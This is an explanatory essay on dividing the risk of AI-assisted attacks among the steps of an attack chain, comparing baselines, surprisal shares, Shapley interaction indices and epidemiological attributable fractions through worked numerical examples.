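Information theorists call −ln uᵢ the *surprisal* of an event with probability uᵢ. It is zero for a certainty and grows as the event becomes less likely. The surprisals of attempt, assistance and success are 0.511, 0.916 and 0.693, which add up to 2.120, or −ln 0.12. Dividing each by the total gives *surprisal shares* of 24%, 43% and 33%. Published work on AI cyber-attacks uses shares of this kind.

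These shares divide up the gap between the attack's probability and certainty, so the least likely step always has the largest share. The 43% for assistance means that this step does the most to stop attacks. It is easy to misread as meaning that 43% of the risk comes from assistance.

Surprisal shares can also disagree with a simple count of failures. Of 1,000 would-be attackers, 400 dropped out at the attempt step, 360 at assistance and 120 at success, so the attempt step stops the most people although its surprisal share is the smallest. The count is equivalent to starting from the all-one baseline and putting in each step's actual probability in the order the steps happen. The probability falls from 1 to 0.6, then to 0.24, then to 0.12, and early steps get the larger drops because they act on more people. Averaging over all six orders gives drops of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.29, or 25%, 42% and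 33%, almost the same as the surprisal shares. Surprisal shows the step where an attacker who gets that far is most likely to fail, while the count shows where the most people drop out.

Unlike the thirds from the all-zero baseline, surprisal shares stay the same when a step in the chain is split in two. Because −ln(ab) = −ln a − ln b, the shares of the two parts add up to the share of the original step. However, surprisal shares depend on where the chain begins. If the analyst starts from attackers who have made an attempt, assistance gets 57% and success 43%.

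### Earlier values and achievable values

The earlier model's values are the right baseline for explaining the rise, but future reductions depend on how far each factor could go down.

An *achievable* baseline sets each factor to the lowest value that available measures could bring it to. Suppose the developer could check people's identities before giving them access, which would shut out most would-be attackers and cut the attempt probability from 0.6 to 0.06. A better filter would cut assistance from 0.4 to 0.3. Success depends mostly on defences outside the developer's control and would fall only from 0.5 to 0.45. With all three measures in place, the risk would be 0.0081. The factors would fall by ratios of 10, 1.33 and 1.11, so the log shares are 85%, 11% and 4%. (The raw-scale shares are 80%, 14% and 5%.) The attempt step had the least *uplift*, or increase from AI, of the three, but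 the developer can cut it most. These shares don't account for the cost of the measures, which could change the order again.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend something close to this for explaining refused loans. An applicant can finish high school but can't become younger, so an explanation that credits only changeable features is more useful. Giving the unchangeable features the same value in the baseline as in the application makes their shares zero. Likewise, a developer with no influence over the success step would leave it at 0.5 in the baseline, and the shares would be 89% for attempts and 11% for assistance.

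### The blind spot for likely steps

If the invented attack has a fourth step, in which the attacker finds a suitable target with probability 0.9 under both the earlier and the new model, the risk becomes 0.108. With the earlier model as the baseline, this step gets no credit on either scale, because its probability is the same in both models. With the all-one baseline, it gets 5%, because its surprisal is only 0.105.

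If defenders cut this step's probability from 0.9 to 0.09, the risk drops by 90%, to 0.0108, even though the step appears negligible in both attributions. In a chain, cutting any factor to a tenth cuts the risk to a tenth, whatever the factor's starting value.

A step's share measures how far its probability is from the baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives the example of a baseline set to the average person. Height and weight then get zero credit for someone who is average in both, even if the model relies on them. Similarly, a step with a probability of 0.9 gets only a small share when the baseline is 1. If AI has not made the step easier, it gets no share when the baseline is its probability before AI.

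This could easily send money to the wrong place. A step may be likely because nobody has tried to stop it, or because nothing can be done about it, as with having an internet connection. Unlike surprisal and uplift, an achievable baseline distinguishes these cases. If 0.09 is achievable for finding a target, that step's share rises from zero to 46%, the same as the share for attempts. If nothing better than 0.9 is achievable, its share correctly stays at zero.

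### The many Shapley values

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they explain a model's predictions. The players are the model's input variables, called *features*. Most models can't run with an input missing, so each feature not yet in the coalition needs a substitute value. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to produce these values: draw them at random, draw them from a conditional distribution, or generate them from the causal structure of the data.

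Each choice defines a different v and therefore a different Shapley value. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, the resulting attributions differ so much that they render "the uniqueness result meaningless". They especially criticize averaging the model's output over all data points that match the features known so far. In one of their examples, the model's output is y² and does not depend on a second variable, x. Almost all the data have x = 1 and a small y, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. Learning that x = 5 therefore tells you that y = 5, so x gets half the credit for the high output. They also trained a model to predict diabetes progression. It ignored seven of its ten variables, but this method gave them credit too.

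"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" favors Baseline Shapley, which uses fixed reference values and assigns zero to features the model doesn't use. The raw-scale Shapley value of a risk model is a Baseline Shapley value. The paper proves that Baseline Shapley is the only method satisfying a list of axioms much like Sun and Sundararajan's, but the proof takes the baseline as given. The paper acknowledges that choosing a baseline is extra work for the user, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

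In that case they suggest averaging the attributions over many baselines. With products, the result can depend on whether we draw the factors together or separately. Suppose two factors are both 1 now, and in past cases they were either both 0 or both 1, equally often. If we draw whole past cases, the average baseline product is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to be explained. If we draw each factor separately, the average is 0.25, which leaves 0.75. An analyst who averages over several earlier AI models should therefore keep each model's values together.

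### References in credit decisions

Lenders in the United States routinely have to choose a baseline, because they must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two example methods from the official commentary. A lender can compare the applicant with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average among all applicants.

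Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, find in a simulation that the choice of comparison group affects explanations much more than errors in the model do. They train a model on simulated credit records and explain each refusal by comparing the applicant with 50 who narrowly passed. These 50 are either a random sample of the narrow passes or the ones the model treats as most similar to the applicant. Switching between the two groups changes the leading reason for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same 50 people, changes it for only about 7%.

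One refused applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with the random sample, late payment contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log odds, while revolving credit contributed −0.07. The similar applicants had all paid late at some point but used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, late payment contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because it was extreme. They regard the choice of comparison group as a policy decision that the Shapley formula can't determine.

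*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) explicitly chooses a member of the advantaged group as the baseline for each candidate, rather than the average candidate, because the audit is meant to test whether the decision would change if the system treated the candidate as a member of that group.

### Uncertain baselines

Even after choosing the right kind of baseline, an analyst may not know its values. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, study this problem for models with yes-or-no features. One of their models accepts a case if at most one of three features is present. They explain its acceptance of a case with none of the features, assuming that the first two are each present in half the population. If the third is present in three quarters of the population, its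 absence scores 0.25 and the absence of each of the others scores 0.1875. If the third is present in only a quarter, the ranking reverses, and its absence scores about 0.08 while the absence of each of the others scores about 0.15.

One remedy is to give a range for each assumed probability and report the resulting range for each score. Because the score is multilinear in these probabilities, its highest and lowest values occur where every probability is at one end of its range. The number of such combinations doubles with each feature, and finding the extremes is computationally hard even for decision trees. In experiments on real data, most rankings depended on the assumed probabilities, even when only the top three features were considered.

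Checking the corners works for a chain too, since there are usually few enough to check them all. Suppose experts put the earlier model's assistance probability between 0.05 and 0.2 and its success probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and agree on 0.5 for attempts. With assistance at 0.05 and success at 0.3, assistance gets 75% of the log gain. With assistance at 0.2 and success at 0.1, assistance gets 28% and success gets 65%. Reporting only that assistance gets 56% would hide the fact that the experts can't say which factor contributed most.

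### When irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more basic criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They examine SHAP scores, the most popular use of Shapley values in machine learning, in which v(S) is the model's average output over all inputs that match the case on the features in S. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, meaning that dropping any feature from the set would remove the guarantee. All other features are irrelevant. They search through models with three or four yes-or-no features and find irrelevant features with higher scores than relevant ones. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that such models exist for any number of features beyond two or three.

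*On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the simplest example. A model has two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 4 when the second is 0, and 0 when the second is 1. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output of 1. But the average output is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only the first is known, and 0.5 when only the second is known. The first feature therefore lowers the average by 0.5 if it is added first and raises it by 0.5 if it is added second, so its score is zero. The second feature lowers the average by 1 if it is added first and does nothing if it is added second, so it scores −0.5 even though it makes no difference to this prediction.

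Létoffé and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original criticism, conclude that the fault is in v, not in Shapley's formula. They replace the average output with a test, so that v(S) is 1 if holding the features in S at their current values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first feature now scores 1 and the second scores 0. They prove that with this v a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. However, the new scores are hard to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, avoid this difficulty by testing the guarantee only on a sample of inputs.

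Whether the original scores are wrong depends on what a reader takes them to measure. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's models outputs 1 if the first feature is present together with at least one of the other two, much like an attack with one required step and two alternative routes. When only the third feature is present, the absence of the first guarantees an output of 0, so the third is irrelevant, but it scores 0.083. That score still has a meaning, because learning that the third feature is present raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2. Someone investigating a near miss might well want to know that one of the routes was open.

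A single chain with a fixed baseline of positive values avoids these failures. Each raw-scale share is the factor's own change times a positive average, so it is zero only if the factor hasn't changed. But Létoffé and colleagues warn that fixed baselines can cause similar problems in other models. Their repair would not help with a chain. If an attack has happened, every step was necessary, so only the full set of steps guarantees the outcome, and each of three steps would get a third, as with the all-zero baseline.

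### How to choose and report a baseline

1. Write down the question before computing any shares. To explain a rise, use earlier values. To find where attempts fail, use ones. To see where measures could reduce the risk, use achievable values. Because some baseline exists for every possible split, choosing one after seeing the results proves nothing.

2. Take the values from one coherent situation. An earlier-model baseline should describe a single model, the same type of attacker and the same definition of each step. Picking the lowest past value of each factor would describe a model that never existed.

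3. For an achievable baseline, name the measure behind each value. If nobody among the intended readers can influence a factor, leave it at its current value, and explain that its zero share reflects this choice.

4. Merge factors that can't move separately. Sudjianto and Burakov treat a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation as one factor, since any two of them determine the third.

5. Put a range on each uncertain baseline value, recompute the shares at every corner, and check whether the leading factor changes.

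6. Publish the baseline and current values of every factor, the two total risks and the scale, along with the shares. Next to any factor with a share near zero, give its current probability and the lowest value that anyone thinks achievable, so that a likely step doesn't disappear from view.

For the invented attack, we might write, "Compared with the earlier model (0.5, 0.1, 0.2; risk 0.01), the new model (0.6, 0.4, 0.5; risk 0.12) raises the risk twelvefold. Assistance accounts for 56% of the rise on the log scale. Because we are uncertain about the earlier values, its share could be anywhere from 28% to 75%, and at the low end success contributes more than assistance."

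## Interaction terms and alternative pathways

Much of the rise in the invented attack's risk comes from factors changing together. Each new value is the baseline value plus a change, so the attempt probability is 0.5 + 0.1, assistance is 0.1 + 0.3 and success is 0.2 + 0.3. Multiplying out these three sums gives eight products. One is the baseline risk of 0.01, and the other seven add up to the rise.

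| Factors that change | Product | Part of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Assistance | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Success | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Attempt and assistance | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Attempt and success | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Assistance and success | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.045 |
| All three | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Total | | 0.110 |

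The three single terms, which are what each change would have added by itself, sum to 0.047. The four interaction terms sum to 0.063, or 57% of the rise. The largest entry in the table is the joint effect of assistance and success. The new model helps more often and its help is more useful, and each change adds more risk when combined with the other.

The raw-scale Shapley value divides each interaction term equally among its members, because a term contributes nothing until all of them have switched. Assistance therefore gets the 0.030 it adds alone, plus half of 0.006, half of 0.045 and a third of 0.009, for a total of 0.0585. Almost half of that total comes from interactions. The share is nearly four fifths for attempts, which has a Shapley value of 0.0095 but would have added only 0.002 alone.

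Investment analysts often leave the joint part undivided. According to Sun and Sundararajan, the standard method compares a portfolio with a benchmark using one term for how the manager spread the money across asset classes, another for the choice of assets within each class, and a "slack" term for the product of the two differences. They think the slack term gives no insight, and see its absence from their own method as an advantage. Leaving it out may be right for judging a fund manager's past year, but someone deciding which change to undo needs to know about the 0.045, because all of it disappears if either assistance or success returns to its old value.

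### What logarithms hide

A chain has no interaction terms on the log scale, but it does have them in the number of successful attacks, which is what matters to the people affected. Out of 1,000 would-be attackers, 120 succeed with the new model. Returning assistance to 0.1 cuts that to 30, preventing 90 attacks. If defenders have already brought the success probability back to 0.2, only 48 attackers succeed, and the same change in assistance cuts that to 12, preventing 36. Successful attacks fall to a quarter in both cases, but the first reduction prevents two and a half times as many.

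This is a general property of products. Let p₀₀ be the risk when neither of two causes is present, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the risks with one of them, and p₁₁ the risk with both. The interaction on the additive scale is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. If the effects multiply exactly, then p₁₁ = p₁₀p₀₁/p₀₀, and substituting this gives

$$p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}=\frac{(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})}{p_{00}}.$$

The right-hand side is zero only if one of the causes has no effect. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) concludes more generally that two causes which both affect an outcome must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two factors "interact" is therefore not very informative without saying on which scale and why that scale matters.

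### Reversing one factor at a time

A *single-factor reversal* resets one factor to its baseline value, which removes every term in the expansion that contains that factor. The earlier calculation, whose pieces added up to more than the rise, used this method. For assistance, the removed terms are 0.030, 0.006, 0.045 and 0.009, which sum to 0.090.

| Factor | Change made alone | Raw-scale Shapley value | Single-factor reversal |
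|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.002 (2%) | 0.0095 (9%) | 0.020 (18%) |
| Assistance | 0.030 (27%) | 0.0585 (53%) | 0.090 (82%) |
| Success | 0.015 (14%) | 0.0420 (38%) | 0.072 (65%) |
| Total | 0.047 (43%) | 0.110 (100%) | 0.182 (165%) |

Measuring each change alone leaves out the interaction terms. Adding up the effects of reversing each change counts each pair term twice and the triple term three times. Shapley values count every term once, so they add up to the total change in risk but don't predict the effect of any particular reversal. A manager who reads "assistance, 53%" as the effect of restoring the old refusals would expect the risk to fall by 0.0585, but it would fall by 0.09.

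A reversal correctly predicts the effect of restoring one factor, but adding the results of separate reversals gives a bad prediction of the effect of restoring several together. For assistance and success, the separate reductions add up to 0.162, which is more than the entire risk of 0.12. Restoring both actually reduces the risk by 0.108.

Knowing the interactions can also help someone who can't reverse the most important factor. VanderWeele and Knol suggest looking in such cases for another factor whose removal would eliminate most of the first one's effect. Suppose the developer can't make the new model refuse more often. The rise in assistance now adds 0.09 to the risk. Better defences that brought success back to 0.2 would cut that increase by 60%, to 0.036, whereas bringing attempts back to 0.5 would cut it by only 17%.

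### Attributable fractions above 100%

Epidemiologists have argued about totals like 165% for decades. They define the *attributable fraction* of an exposure as the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Smoking quadruples the rate and drinking triples it, so the rates multiply exactly, as in a chain.

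Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate without smoking would be 3, so 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, are attributable to smoking. Without drinking it would be 4, so 8 of every 12, or 67%, are attributable to drinking. The same expansion as before splits the 12 cases into 1 from background, 3 from smoking alone, 2 from drinking alone, and 6 from the interaction. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to 142% because both include the 6 interaction cases.

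It is a mistake to assume that the percentages attributed to different causes cannot add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health wrote a paper, never published but widely discussed, that attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and replied that far less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because a single case can have several causes, so the sum "has no upper limit". A developer would make the same mistake by arguing that if 82% of a rise is due to the model's assistance, weaker defences elsewhere can be responsible for at most 18%.

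Rothman and Greenland describe disease in terms of *sufficient causes*, which are minimal sets of conditions that together inevitably produce it. A sufficient cause resembles a chain, and a disease with several sufficient causes resembles a harm with several pathways. Any condition that belongs to every sufficient cause has an attributable fraction of 100%. In a model with a single chain of ten steps, each step would have an attributable fraction of 100%, because making any one of them impossible stops the attack, and the fractions would add up to 1,000%.

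Rothman and Greenland are also sceptical of dividing the joint part at all. Some fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and also eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and considers it genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds white corn, considers it environmental. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. A Shapley calculation that starts with neither the genes nor the diet would assign half to each. Symmetry requires this split, but no observation of the birds could confirm or refute it. The same is true of the equal split of the 0.045 between assistance and success.

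### Sequential and average fractions

In 1995, Eide and Gefeller proposed a way to make the fractions add up. Remove the exposures one after another, and credit each with the further reduction it brings. If PAF(S) is the fraction of cases prevented by removing all the exposures in a set S, the *sequential attributable fraction* of exposure j after S is

$$\mathrm{SAF}_{j\mid S}=\mathrm{PAF}(S\cup\{j\})-\mathrm{PAF}(S).$$

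*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* repeats an earlier example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust accounts for the remaining 10.0%.

Eide and Gefeller recommended starting with the exposure that has the largest attributable fraction on its own. For the invented attack, this assigns 82% of the rise in risk to assistance, then 16% to success and 2% to attempts. In the paper on sequential chains, the preferred order is causal. Returning the attack's factors to their old values in that order assigns 18% to attempts, 68% to assistance and 14% to success, whereas switching them to their new values in the same order assigned 65% to success. An analyst who uses causal order therefore also has to specify whether the factors are being switched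 to their new values or returned to their old ones.

Eide and Gefeller also proposed the *average attributable fraction*, the mean of an exposure's sequential fractions over all orders. This is the Shapley value with PAF(S) as the value of coalition S. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests using the unaveraged fractions to plan interventions that will be introduced one after another. If a developer will install an identity check in March and a better filter in June, the order is known, and averaging it with orders that won't happen makes the forecast worse.

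All these calculations assume that removing one factor doesn't change the others. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, argue that this is often false. A better diet prevents some strokes, but it also lowers blood pressure, so a later blood-pressure programme would prevent fewer. They use data on ten risk factors for stroke from a study in 32 countries, draw a causal graph of which factors affect which others, and simulate the population again after each removal. They find that sequential fractions that ignore these effects can be badly biased, but that the errors may partly cancel in the average fractions.

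The same thing could happen in the invented attack. If restoring the old refusals also discouraged people from asking, and attempts fell back to 0.5, the risk would drop by 0.095 instead of 0.09. That difference is small, but if refusals drove attackers to some other tool, the model could overstate the drop by much more.

### Deciding whom to protect first

The case for examining additive interactions is strongest when resources are limited. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, trace the argument to papers from 1980, including one by Rothman, Greenland and Walker. Those papers argued that interaction in public health means a departure from additivity of risk differences, to the extent that a decision's costs depend on how many cases it causes or prevents.

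VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 0.02 to 0.05 in the first group and from 0.04 to 0.10 in the second. The ratio is 2.5 in both, so a multiplicative analysis gives no reason to prefer either group. But the doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. If we change the 0.10 to 0.09, the second group's ratio drops to 2.25. Choosing by ratio would then send the doses to the first group, even though they would cure three extra people there and five in the second.

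The same problem can occur with real data. In one study of lung cancer, the risk was 0.0011 for people with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos only, 0.0095 with smoking only and 0.0450 with both. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about 6 and a smoker's by less than 5. Yet if these differences are causal, removing asbestos would prevent 355 cases for every 10,000 exposed smokers and 56 for every 10,000 exposed non-smokers. If there is only enough money to clear asbestos from some homes, starting with smokers' homes would therefore prevent more cases.

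Researchers seldom report interaction on the additive scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed interaction in some form and only one gave a measure of it on the additive scale. They attribute this largely to convenience, because standard software prints the multiplicative result automatically. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that more recent work favours the additive scale, partly because it helps to identify where disease can be prevented.

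Ratios may have the advantage of being more stable from one setting to another. In a comparison of 125 meta-analyses, effects varied detectably between studies in 47% of them when measured as risk differences, against 35% when measured as odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol aren't sure whether this reflects the effects themselves or only the power of the tests. If ratios do carry over better, an evaluator who finds that a model quadruples the chance of getting through a laboratory step might reasonably apply that factor of four to other groups of attackers. The number of attacks that a safeguard would prevent still depends on each group's starting risk, so the ratio has to be converted back into a difference before it is used to allocate a budget.

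### Interaction indices

A model with three factors has seven terms, few enough to publish in full, but a model with ten has 1,023. An *interaction index* shortens the list by setting a maximum group size, often two, and dividing the terms for larger groups among the groups that remain.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, leave terms below the maximum size unchanged. With a maximum of two, each factor gets what its change adds alone. Each pair gets its own term plus a share of every larger term that contains it. Larger terms are split equally among their pairs, so the invented attack's triple term of 0.009 gives 0.003 to each of the three pairs. Dhamdhere et al. prove that this is the only index that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms plus a fifth, under which groups below the maximum size get no part of a larger group's joint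 effect.

In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) start from a different property of Shapley values. Suppose we want to predict v(S) for every coalition by adding up one number for each member. The Shapley values are the numbers that fit best, in a weighted least-squares sense, among those that get the total exactly right. Faith-Shap also allows numbers for groups of up to ℓ members and chooses all the numbers E_T to minimise

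$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le \ell}E_T\Bigr)^2,$$

where μ(S) is a fixed weight that depends only on the size of S, and the fit has to be exact for the empty coalition and the full one. For three factors and a maximum group size of two, the solution takes a sixth of the triple term away from each factor and adds half of it to each pair.

| Entry | Exact term | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
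|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Assistance | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0285 |
| Success | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0135 |
| Attempt and assistance | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.0105 |
| Attempt and success | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| Assistance and success | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.0495 |
| All three | 0.009 | | |
| Total | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both describe the attack much better than three Shapley values do. If only attempts and success had changed, the risk would have risen by 0.020. Adding the Shapley values for those two changes gives an estimate of 0.0515, while Shapley-Taylor gives 0.023 and Faith-Shap gives 0.0215. Faith-Shap is off by 0.0015 for every combination of one or two changes. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single changes and off by 0.003 for pairs.

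Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to replace the older Shapley interaction index, which gives each of the three pairs in a triple term half of that term, so a joint effect of size c adds up to 1.5c. Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor scores a single factor only by what it does alone. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 because some pairs don't get on. Shapley-Taylor gives each person zero and each pair a positive score, which wrongly suggests that working in pairs helps. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 used in the example.

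On a chain, however, Faith-Shap can give a negative entry to a factor whose rise can only increase the risk. If success in the invented attack had risen to 0.7 instead of 0.5, the triple term would be 0.015, and the entry for attempts would be 0.002 − 0.0025 = −0.0005. A reader might conclude that the extra attempts had slightly reduced the risk. Shapley-Taylor never gives a negative entry for a chain in which every factor has risen, which seems a good reason to prefer it there.

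An interaction index still needs a baseline, and changing the baseline changes every entry. With an all-zero baseline, the whole 0.12 becomes a three-way term, which Shapley-Taylor splits equally, giving each pair 0.04 whatever the individual probabilities are. On the log scale, every interaction entry for a chain is zero. The indices are most useful when the full list would be unmanageable, as in the language models that Dhamdhere and colleagues examine. In a film review containing the phrase "won't be disappointed", they find an interaction that accounts for 78% of the change in a sentiment score. Few chains in AI risk models are long enough to need such a summary.

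### A second pathway

The interaction terms have all been positive so far because every step of a chain needs the others. Alternative routes make them negative. The earlier intruder gets in with probability 0.44, either by phishing (0.3) or by an independent software exploit (0.2). Blocking phishing reduces the risk by 0.24 and blocking the exploit reduces it by 0.14, which together make 0.38, or 86% of the risk. The remaining 0.06 is the probability that both routes would have worked, in which case blocking only one doesn't help.

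The two kinds of interaction can cancel out. Pearce and Greenland imagine a cohort of two people exposed to two causes of a disease. The first falls ill after either exposure, and the second only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and both together make two ill, so the additive interaction is zero. The figures would be the same if each person responded to a different exposure and nothing interacted. An interaction term is a net figure, so in a model with both required steps and alternative routes, a term near zero may be the sum of large positive and negative effects.

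Even when two pathways don't overlap, the second can make the ranking depend on the scale. Suppose each attacker chooses one of two routes. Let x be the probability that an attacker chooses the first route and gets help from an AI model, and y the probability that they then succeed. The second route uses a tool bought from criminals, and z is the probability that an attacker chooses it and succeeds. The total risk is R = xy + z. Between two years, x and y each rise from 0.1 to 0.5 and z rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so R rises from 0.02 to 0.36.

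| Measure | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change made alone | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Raw-scale Shapley value | 0.12 (35%) | 0.12 (35%) | 0.10 (29%) |
| Shapley share of ln R | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Single-factor reversal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

z ranks last on the raw scale but first on the log scale. This couldn't happen in a single chain, where switching the factor with the larger ratio always gives the larger risk, whichever other factors have switched. Here, whether x or z gives the larger risk depends on y. When y is 0.1, switching x brings the risk to 0.06 and switching z to 0.12, so z is ahead by 0.06, or a factor of 2. When y is 0.5, switching x brings the risk to 0.26 and switching z to 0.16, so x is ahead by 0.10, or a factor of about 1.6. The raw-scale average ranks x above z because 0.10 is more than 0.06, while the log-scale average reverses that order because 2 is more than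 1.6.

A developer choosing between measures should probably not use either set of Shapley shares. Both sets make x, y and z look nearly equal, but restoring x or y would prevent twice as much harm as restoring z.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) discusses almost the same function, x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with every variable going from 0 to 1. Each variable gets a Shapley value of 1, although resetting x₂ or x₃ changes the result by 2 and resetting x₁ changes it by only 1. The paper proposes giving credit to groups of interacting variables instead of dividing it within the groups. In the example with two routes, the AI pathway would get 0.24 and the bought tool 0.10. The proposal does not help with a single chain, because all the factors interact and so form one group that gets all the credit.

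Grouping does stop the raw-scale ranking from depending on an arbitrary choice, the number of steps the analyst divides each pathway into. Without grouping, if the analyst had described the AI route in three steps whose probabilities all rose by the same ratio, each step would get a third of 0.24, or 0.08. The bought tool, still at 0.10, would then rank first, although neither the attackers nor the risk had changed.

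### Adding up attributions by pathway

Because of the additivity axiom, an analyst can compute attributions within each pathway and then add them up for any factor that appears in more than one. Sun and Sundararajan apply their method to an online shop whose expected sales are a sum over all routes through the website. Each route contributes its number of visitors times the probabilities of the clicks along it. An attack model with several pathways has the same mathematical form.

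This procedure also lets an analyst use logarithms without reversing the ranking. LMDI converts log gains back into risk. If we apply it to each route separately, x and y get 0.12 each and z gets 0.10, the same as their raw-scale Shapley values. The ranking reversed earlier because taking the logarithm of the total creates interactions between two routes whose risks add.

Averaging the factors over the pathways before computing anything is much riskier. In the advertising example, this averaging made the doubled prices seem to lower the bill. Sun and Sundararajan conclude that "aggregating the attributions is more meaningful than attributing with aggregates".

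Suppose that, in a risk model, a new AI system doubles every attacker's chance of success and also attracts many beginners.

| Group | Attempts a year | Success probability | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, before | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Beginners, before | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Skilled, after | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Beginners, after | 1,900 | 0.02 | 38 |

Successful attacks rise from 11 to 58, an increase of 47. For skilled attackers, the whole increase of 10 comes from the higher success probability. For beginners, the extra attempts account for 1,800 × 0.015 = 27 and the higher success probability for 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Across both groups, the extra attempts account for 27 of the additional successful attacks and the higher success probability for 20.

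We now compute the attribution from the totals. Attempts rise from 200 to 2,000, and the average success probability falls from 0.055 to 0.029 because most attackers are now beginners. The attribution is +75.6 for attempts and −28.6 for success probability. These also add up to 47, so a check on the total wouldn't reveal the problem. Restoring the old success probabilities in both groups would prevent 29 of the 58 attacks, but a manager with only the totals and this attribution would think that defences were improving and would spend everything on discouraging attempts.

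Separate calculations for each exposure can also mislead if each leaves out the others. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* considers two exposures that never occur in the same person. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples theirs. A standard formula gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which add up to 54.2%, but the fraction for both together is only about 44%. The excess arises because each calculation ignores the other exposure's cases, not because of an interaction. For every 10 background cases, the exposures add 2 and 6, making 18 in total. The formula divides 2 by 12 and 6 by 16. Dividing both by 18 gives 11% and 33%, which add up correctly. Similarly, teams that model different attack pathways should exchange expected numbers of attacks before anyone converts them to percentages.

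## Correlated factors

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right total even when the steps depend strongly on each other, but the dependence makes the total much harder to divide among the steps. Factors can be correlated in two ways, which need different remedies. Events can happen together, as when one outage disables two safeguards, and estimates can be wrong together, as when an expert who overestimates the probability of one step of an attack also overestimates the next.

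### Two safeguards and one outage

Suppose a developer has a filter that screens requests to an AI model and a monitor that reviews the model's answers. Each misses 10% of harmful requests. If they failed independently, 1% of harmful requests would get past both. But both rely on the same classification service, which is down for 5% of harmful requests, and during an outage everything gets past both. The outage is a *common cause*, a condition that makes several safeguards fail together.

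Let q be the probability that a safeguard fails while the service is running. Then 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1, so q is 0.0526. The probability that both safeguards fail is

$$0.05+0.95\,q^2=0.0526,$$

or 5.3% instead of 1%. (It equals q only because outages cause exactly half of each safeguard's failures.)

Written as a chain, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.1 × 0.526. The second factor is high because the filter's failure is often caused by an outage, which also makes the monitor fail. The surprisals are 2.303 and 0.642, so the filter gets 78% of the total and the monitor 22%. Putting the monitor first reverses these shares. Averaging the two orders gives each 50%, which at least treats identical safeguards equally.

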